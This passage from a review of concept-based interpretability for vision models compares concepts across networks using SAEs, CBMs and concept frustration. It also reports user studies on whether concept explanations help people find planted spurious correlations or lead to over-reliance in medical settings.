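where wₖ lists the amount of the dimension in each picture and w′ is its match in the other model. Since lists without negative numbers always overlap somewhat, the researchers corrected the scores by shuffling the pictures.

The corrected scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while two runs of the method on the same model typically agreed at 0.84. Even the most universal dimensions therefore recurred only partially.

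Online participants then judged 1,059 of the dimensions by looking at the 64 pictures that scored highest on each. They found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. About 80% of the most universal dimensions were semantic or mixed. This is compatible with VGG-16's visual bias, because a network can share its semantic dimensions with other networks and still have many visual ones.

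Models with more universal dimensions also agreed better with people's odd-one-out choices (a correlation of 0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of the choices and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted how universal its dimensions were. Fine-tuning on human similarity judgements raised universality in eight of nine models.

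However, removing a dimension that occurred in only one model damaged the reconstruction of that model's similarity table about as much as removing a universal one. An explanation that mentions only the nameable dimensions can therefore leave out a large part of the latent space. The choice of pictures may also favour human categories, since THINGS consists of everyday objects sorted by name. Models ranked similarly on a second collection with cluttered backgrounds, but it also shows everyday objects.

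### Finding what one model represents and another does not

Comparing two models can reveal a concept that one of them lacks. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, do this without requiring a one-to-one match. Their method, RSVC, uses CRAFT to find ten concepts per class in model 1. It then fits a linear map W that predicts the amounts of these concepts, U₁, from model 2's activation vectors, A₂, by minimising

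average of (A₂W − U₁)² + λ × (sum of the absolute weights in W).

A concept's similarity score is the correlation between its predicted and actual amounts on new pictures. A high score means that model 2 contains the information, though possibly spread over many units.

To test RSVC, the researchers trained two networks to recognise birds. For the first, they put a pink square on 70% of the pictures of a duck called the common eider, so the square was a useful clue. For the second, they put it on half of all pictures, so it was useless. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first network, and the second network's similarity to it was about zero. Two other concepts still had high similarity, so RSVC correctly located the difference the researchers had introduced.

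They also tested whether low similarity affects a model's answers. They replaced the amounts of one concept in model 1 with those predicted from model 2, rebuilt the activation vectors and ran the classifier. Poor predictions changed the answers if the concept was important to the class, but had little effect otherwise.

In one comparison, a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. Predictions from a small vision transformer of how strongly this concept appeared in each picture were too high for weight plates and too low for pictures with people. The pictures where a concept is strongest can be the same for both models even when their concepts differ, so Kondapaneni and colleagues show the pictures with the largest overestimates and underestimates, much as Mahner and colleagues did for people and VGG-16.

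Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, allow concepts to have curved shapes. They treat each dense cluster of activation vectors as a concept and give every vector a degree of membership in each cluster. Two representations agree if they group the same pairs of picture patches together:

alignment = 1 − average over pairs of |closeness in one − closeness in the other|.

Researchers can also calculate similarity for a single pair of concepts. In their middle layers, DINO and MAE, two transformers trained without labels, had closely matching concepts for zebra stripes and blurriness, but not for one that seemed to involve fountains and fog.

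Their sanity check assumes that a layer should resemble neighbouring layers more than distant ones. For the vector that summarises the whole picture, the curved clusters met this condition in 75 to 100% of layers, depending on the model, compared with 16 to 33% for MCD's flat subspaces. For vectors representing parts of the picture, ordinary k-means clustering did as well as the curved clusters on two of the four models. The check helps reject methods that distort a representation, but a method can pass it with clusters that mean nothing to people.

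### Translating between models without sharing concepts

Researchers use "concept alignment" for at least two different properties. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, separate them for pairs of models that each have an SAE:

- **Translation:** encoding a picture with one model's SAE and decoding it with the other's gives the second model's activation vector for that picture.
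- **Concept consistency:** both SAEs give the picture the same amounts of the same features.

In theory, each property implies the other if the SAEs rebuild their inputs perfectly and no two lists of features produce the same vector. Real SAEs don't meet the second condition because they have more features than the vectors have dimensions. Suppose an SAE has the directions (1, 0) for "horse", (0, 1) for "stripes" and (1, 1) for "zebra". The vector (1, 1) can mean either "horse" plus "stripes" or "zebra" alone, so a translation between two models could be perfect even if their SAEs list different features for the same picture.

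Dhimoila and colleagues trained SAEs on three vision models and scored both properties by how well concepts carried over from one model to another:

| What the training rewarded besides rebuilding the input | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Concept consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Both, with 1% of pictures paired and overall statistics matched | 0.73 | 0.80 |

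Separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily, so feature 17 in one would correspond to feature 17 in the other only by chance. The zero in the first row therefore does not show that the models share no concepts. Matching the features' overall statistics without any paired pictures also left consistency at zero. If "striped" and "spotted" are equally common, swapping them leaves many of those statistics unchanged, but a few paired pictures would reveal the swap.

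The researchers also checked the scores against human judgement. Participants saw the top pictures for a feature and chose which of two sets showed its counterpart in another model. For features with good alignment scores, the odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high as without alignment training, and 1.5 times as high as for features with poor scores.

### Whether SAE directions contain human-chosen concepts

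An SAE's features have no names at first, while a CBM's directions come with human labels. Rocchi and colleagues therefore train both on the same network and ask whether the SAE's directions can be combined to give the CBM's. For a human-chosen direction v and SAE directions dⱼ, they find the non-negative amounts αⱼ that minimise

‖v − Σ αⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ αⱼ.

A concept cone is the set of all vectors that such sums can produce. For example, the cone for the SAE directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) is the wedge between them. It contains their sum, (2, 1), but not (0, 1), whose nearest point in the cone is (0.5, 0.5). Coverage is the total squared length of the rebuilt directions divided by that of the originals. If the penalty is negligible, (0, 1) is rebuilt as (0.5, 0.5) and has a coverage of 0.5.

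Coverage alone turns out to be useless as evidence. Rocchi and colleagues compared trained SAEs with random, untrained ones, and the random ones had higher coverage every time. They also measured predictability, the share of the variance in the CBM's concept scores that a linear map can predict from the SAE's features:

| Network and pictures | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | Predictability, trained | Predictability, random |
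|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Vision transformer, birds | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Random directions are spread across the space, so their cone contains nearly everything. Predictability does distinguish trained SAEs from random ones, clearly on ImageNet but much less on birds, where a random SAE scores 0.85, which would look impressive without the comparison.

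The reference is also imperfect because the main experiments used a jointly trained CBM, the kind most prone to leakage. Rocchi and colleagues report similar conclusions with other CBMs. They describe a match as agreement with one human vocabulary, not as proof that the SAE found the right concepts.

### When a latent variable means a human concept

All of these methods compare amounts across a fixed set of pictures, so, like probes, they can confuse stripes with the dry grass that zebras often stand in.

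*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* gives a stricter definition, based on interventions. Imagine that a person has a knob for each property of a picture, such as one for the amount of stripes, s, and one for the amount of dry grass, g. Both run from 0 to 1. The person turns the knobs and watches a latent variable z. The variable is aligned with "striped" if it meets two conditions:

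- With the stripes fixed, turning the other knobs doesn't change z.
- As the stripes increase, the average value of z always moves in the same direction or stays put.

The second condition allows for random noise in z. Four possible variables show how the definition works:

| Latent variable | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| z = 2s + 1 | Met | Met |
| z = s + 0.5g | Not met, because grass changes z | Met |
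| z = (s − 0.5)² | Met | Not met, because plain and fully striped animals get the same value |
| z = g | Not met | Met, but only because stripes have no effect |

The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, which means that each latent variable carries information about at most one property. The third variable shows why disentanglement isn't enough for a person to understand a variable. The last one shows that a variable must also respond to the concept "striped" to actually be aligned with it.

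An evaluator can measure violations of the first condition by fixing the stripes, changing everything else and recording the largest shift in the average of z. If z = s + 0.5g, and dry grass is fully present in half of the pictures and absent from the rest, the average is s + 0.25. Adding the grass to every picture or removing it from all of them shifts the average by 0.25.

The definition also explains leakage. If the first condition holds for every concept variable, none of them can carry information about an unlisted property, so they can't help predict a label that depends only on such properties.

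The main difficulty for an evaluator is getting pictures in which only one property changes, which image editing can only approximate. The simple definition also assumes that a person's concepts can vary independently, though the framework extends to concepts that influence one another. Finally, the condition about moving in one direction suits "amount of stripes" better than hue, which is circular and has no highest or lowest value.

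### When a missing concept upsets the known ones

A concept missing from a list of human concepts can distort the ones already on it. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, illustrate this with a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other, but going underground brings the traveller closer to both. Without the concept of depth, the traveller can't explain how both distances could shrink at once.

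To detect such cases, the researchers compare two known concepts from a CBM with each direction from an SAE. Let Z be the similarity between the known concepts, and S₁ and S₂ their similarities to the SAE direction. The three are frustrated if

sign of Z ≠ sign of (S₁ × S₂).

For example, if Z is −0.2, S₁ is 0.5 and S₂ is 0.6, the two known concepts are negatively related to each other but positively related to the third. The strength of the frustration is |S₁ × S₂| = 0.3. The score for a pair of concepts is the greatest strength over all SAE directions.

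An ordinary inner product would also count differences that don't affect the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore train a small classifier for the task and replace the inner product q·d with qᵀFd, where

F = average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ.

Here p is the classifier's probability for one of the two answers, and g is the gradient of the classifier's score before it is converted to a probability. The average covers inputs near the boundary between the answers. Two concept directions are similar by this measure if they shift uncertain answers in the same direction.

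In 50 simulations of the traveller's world, the weighted score was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one (p = 0.005), while the ordinary inner product did not differ significantly. In another 600 artificial datasets, the researchers varied whether unlisted concepts supported or contradicted the relations between listed ones. When the unlisted concepts contradicted those relations, CBMs were less accurate and also predicted the listed concepts less well. An unrestricted classifier was equally accurate in both cases, so the task had not become harder.

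The next experiments used two real tasks. For detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which oppose each other, and the missing concept was sentiment intensity, which rises with both. For telling gulls from terns, the known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. In each task, adding the missing concept to the CBM reduced the frustration between the two known concepts.

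This is weak evidence that the method works on real data. The p-value was 0.0488 for each task, from ten training runs that shared much of their data. The researchers had also picked concepts they already knew formed a frustrated set, so the experiment did not test whether the method can discover a missing concept.

Frustration can also occur without a logical contradiction. Positive and negative sentiment can oppose each other overall and still both rise with intensity, even after intensity is added to the list of concepts. The frustration score can also grow with the size of the SAE, because it is the largest value over all directions. An evaluator should therefore compare it with the score from a random SAE of the same size. If the trained SAE scores clearly higher, the most frustrating direction is a good place to look for a missing concept. The evaluator can inspect the inputs that activate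 that direction, ask an expert to name it, and retrain the CBM with the new concept to see whether its answers and the other concepts improve.

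## Testing whether concept explanations help people find a model's faults

A person can receive a correct explanation and still not notice what is wrong with a model. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee x-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. The tag is a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the label in the data but has nothing to do with the disease. Even if the engineer computes correct TCAV scores for bone spurs and other medical signs, those scores won't reveal the tag.

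An explanation can also be too complicated to use. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out that a list of all a network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could understand it.

### How to plant a fault and see who finds it

To test whether an explanation helps, researchers can give a model a fault they know about:

1. Add a misleading clue, such as a hospital tag, to the training pictures of one class, and train a network on them. Train a second network without the clue.
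2. Check that the first network relies on the clue. Adebayo and colleagues take pictures that the network assigns to other classes, add the clue, and measure the share that switch to the tagged class. They call a network faulty if the share is above 0.85 and sound if it is below 0.1.
3. Divide people into groups at random. One group sees pictures, the network's answers and the explanation. The control group sees the same pictures and answers without the explanation.
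4. Ask questions that have a right answer, such as what the network will say about a new picture, or whether it relies on the tag.

The control group has to see the network's answers because people can find many faults from those alone. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) mentions Twitter's automatic picture cropping, which users noticed favoured white people just by looking at the results. Some participants should also see a network without the fault, since an explanation that makes people suspicious of every model would otherwise look effective. Colin and colleagues added a group that saw heat maps unrelated to the model, in case any extra material made people pay more attention.

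Reported trust is a poor substitute for such questions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that explanations raised clinicians' trust, but trust also depended on whether they agreed with the diagnosis. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that clinicians may rely on AI advice even when they say they are sceptical of it. Asking whether a model is fit for use is a poor substitute too, because people in Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies approved a model even when they knew it was biased.

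### Faults that people do not suspect

Adebayo and colleagues planted three clues: a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. When the researchers included these among the concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When they compared only the ordinary medical concepts, the scores of the faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly, so an engineer who didn't suspect the tag would have seen nothing unusual.

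They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network that recognises dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some participants about possible spurious clues. The table gives the median ratings:

| What people saw | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
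| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV scores and a warning rejected the faulty network. But people with TCAV scores rated the sound and faulty networks one point apart whether or not they had been warned, so the scores may have made unwarned people more cautious too. The ratings also have the weakness that Sixt and colleagues noticed, since someone might recognise a fault and still recommend the network.

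*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful that some explanations may help detect unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a common measure for comparing explanations. But even if an explanation differs between a faulty and a sound network, an engineer who has only the faulty network must still recognise that something is wrong.

### Explanations that did worse than guessing

Sixt and colleagues asked people directly what a network relied on. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals that differ in the position of their legs, and designed the pictures so that colour and the shape of the body's blocks also partly predicted the species. They changed one property at a time and confirmed that the network used all three but did not respond consistently to the background or the animal's posture.

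Participants judged whether each of these five properties was relevant. The control group saw 50 pictures sorted by the network's score. A second group saw concepts found by a version of ICE, the factorisation method, as example pictures with highlighted regions. A third saw counterfactuals, which are pictures altered to raise or lower the network's score. After exclusions, 192 people remained:

| What people saw | All five properties | Colour | Background |
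|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted pictures | 80.8% correct | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Concepts | 32.2% correct | 32.2% | 18.6% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% correct | 82.3% | 79.0% |

Participants who saw the concepts scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so the concepts misled them. Most thought the background mattered and the colour did not, when the opposite was true. One complained that every picture had at least the entire animal highlighted, so they could not separate the legs from the colour or the shape.

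This is strong evidence against showing people highlighted regions without names, but weaker evidence against concepts in general. The five concepts had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34 with the network's score, and they had no names. A label such as "blue body" might have prevented much of the confusion.

### Learning to predict a model

Colin and colleagues tested understanding by prediction, with 1,150 participants. In each of three rounds, people studied five pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, because an explanation can give away the answer. The researchers define

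usefulness = accuracy of people who studied explanations / accuracy of people who did not.

One network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. Half of its answers were wrong, so naming the right animal would be a poor way to predict them. After three rounds, people without explanations correctly predicted 62.9% of its answers, and those who had studied Grad-CAM heat maps predicted 84.1%, a usefulness of 1.34. Some heat maps also helped people predict how a network classified leaves. None helped with a network that often confused two species of fox.

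Standard faithfulness scores did not predict which heat maps would help people, and some of the most faithful heat maps were among the least useful. Colin and colleagues suspect that heat maps failed for the two fox species because the highlighted parts look alike in both, so people need to know what the network detects in those parts as well as which parts it uses. Concepts could in principle supply this information, but the experiment didn't test them.

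### Concepts as a second opinion

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran a much larger test of concept explanations, with 705 people. One task was to spot fraudulent emails, using concepts such as "time pressure", and the other was to tell two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each model used only six concepts, partly because Ramaswamy and colleagues had found that people struggle with long lists. Each participant judged ten items, two of which the model got wrong.

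| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Always accepting the model's answer would give 80% accuracy. Overall, neither kind of concept explanation was significantly better than the answer alone. But when the model misclassified an email, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw fixed concepts. The evidence for this benefit is fairly weak (p = 0.047), and the contrast was not significant for sparrows.

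About a third of the participants who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer. Those who did change concepts may simply have been more careful, although the same exclusion made no difference for emails. Participants changed 33% of the wrong sparrow concepts and 5% of the right ones, so they could often tell which were wrong but left most of the errors uncorrected.

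The people who changed sparrow concepts were more accurate than those who saw only the answer, but they agreed less that the system could outperform a novice. Seeing the model's mistakes may have lowered their trust in it. That is a good result if the mistakes are real, but it would count as a failure on a trust questionnaire.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology used a concept bottleneck model for skin disease. The model classified 70% of the pictures in the study correctly. Seven participants changed its concepts, 93 times in all. The researchers also had 104 people play blackjack with a similar model. They conclude that concepts brought people's choices closer to the model's without significantly improving accuracy, and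 that people's trust in the model was sometimes misplaced. However, every clinician saw concepts, so the dermatology part of the study can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of the model's answer.

### Over-reliance in medicine

Most medical studies test heat maps, text or example pictures instead of concepts. These studies are still relevant because any explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. A biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. That drop is the combined effect of the biased model and its explanations. Michigan Engineering reports that, in what appears to be the same experiment, a reasonably accurate model raised accuracy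 by 4.4 points with heat maps and by less than 3 without them.

Expertise seems to protect people from being misled by wrong explanations. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin disease in which lay people trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, while clinicians were not misled. DHInsights, apparently covering the same study, reports that a wrong answer lowered lay participants' accuracy by 14.6%, or by 21.1% when it came with a written explanation. When the model was right, the explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4%.

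But clinicians can also be misled. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer decisions. When the system displayed high confidence, they trusted it more, relied on it too much and became less accurate.

An explanation can also make some people less accurate even when the average error falls. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 with the model's estimate, and 14.3 when they also saw an explanation based on typical examples. The last improvement was not significant, and some sonographers did worse with the explanation than without it.

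### Auditing an explanation before people see it

An evaluator can screen out some unreliable explanations before recruiting participants. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) audited explanations of 40 retinal photographs in terms of three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. They compared MedSAM, which outlines these structures, with a vision-language model that answers questions about them.

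They divided each photograph into about seven regions, blacked out 50 different combinations of them, and recorded how much each concept score changed. They then trained a surrogate model to predict these changes from which regions were missing. They weighted each altered picture by exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between its activation vector and the original's in a separate network, so pictures closer to the original counted for more. The parameter σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

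For faithfulness, they correlated the amount of relevant evidence removed with the size of the change in the concept score. For stability, they added a date or a hospital logo and measured how much the explanation still overlapped with the original one. The ranges cover four collections of photographs:

| Test | MedSAM | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in score changes that the surrogate predicted | 0.85 | 0.51 |
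| Faithfulness for blood vessels | 0.13–0.50 | 0.58–0.71 |
| Faithfulness for lesions | 0.41–0.62 | 0.18–0.45 |
| Stability for the optic disc, with a date added | 0.96–0.98 | 0.43–0.67 |
| Stability for lesions, with a date added | 0.43–0.60 | 0.98–1.00 |

Neither system was better in every respect, so a single reliability score would be misleading. The vision-language model's explanations hardly changed when a date appeared, but its lesion score also changed only slightly when lesions were removed. Stability isn't enough, because a system that reported lesions in every photograph would be stable but useless. Both systems gave similar results when the analysis was repeated on unchanged photographs, which rules out random variation as a major problem, but they could still be making consistent mistakes.

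The audit is small, and black patches make the photographs unnatural. It tests whether a concept score depends on the right part of a picture, but not whether a diagnosis depends on that concept. Mollapour and colleagues did not test whether their audit helps clinicians notice errors.

### Faults that people found and repaired

Explanations can help people judge when to rely on a model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites a study in which experts with heat maps more often followed correct predictions and overruled wrong ones. Concepts have the further advantage that people can change them. Furby and colleagues describe a document recommendation system whose recommendations became 20 to 47% more accurate after people edited the concepts the system had attributed to them.

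They also describe an experiment with a model that had learned from data where certain concepts occurred together, and then had to work on data where they no longer did. Participants looked at examples and the model's predictions, and chose which concepts to remove from its calculation. Removing the concepts they chose improved the model more than removing concepts at random, and nearly as much as retraining it. Named concepts therefore let people correct a model without changing its code or collecting new data.

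However, the researchers already knew the data had changed. The experiment shows that people can use concepts to repair a fault once they have reason to look for one, which fits Adebayo and colleagues' result for people who received a warning. To test whether concepts also help people find faults they don't suspect, researchers could give engineers a mix of sound and faulty models without a warning and let them remove any concepts they distrust. The researchers could then measure each model's accuracy on pictures without the planted clue.
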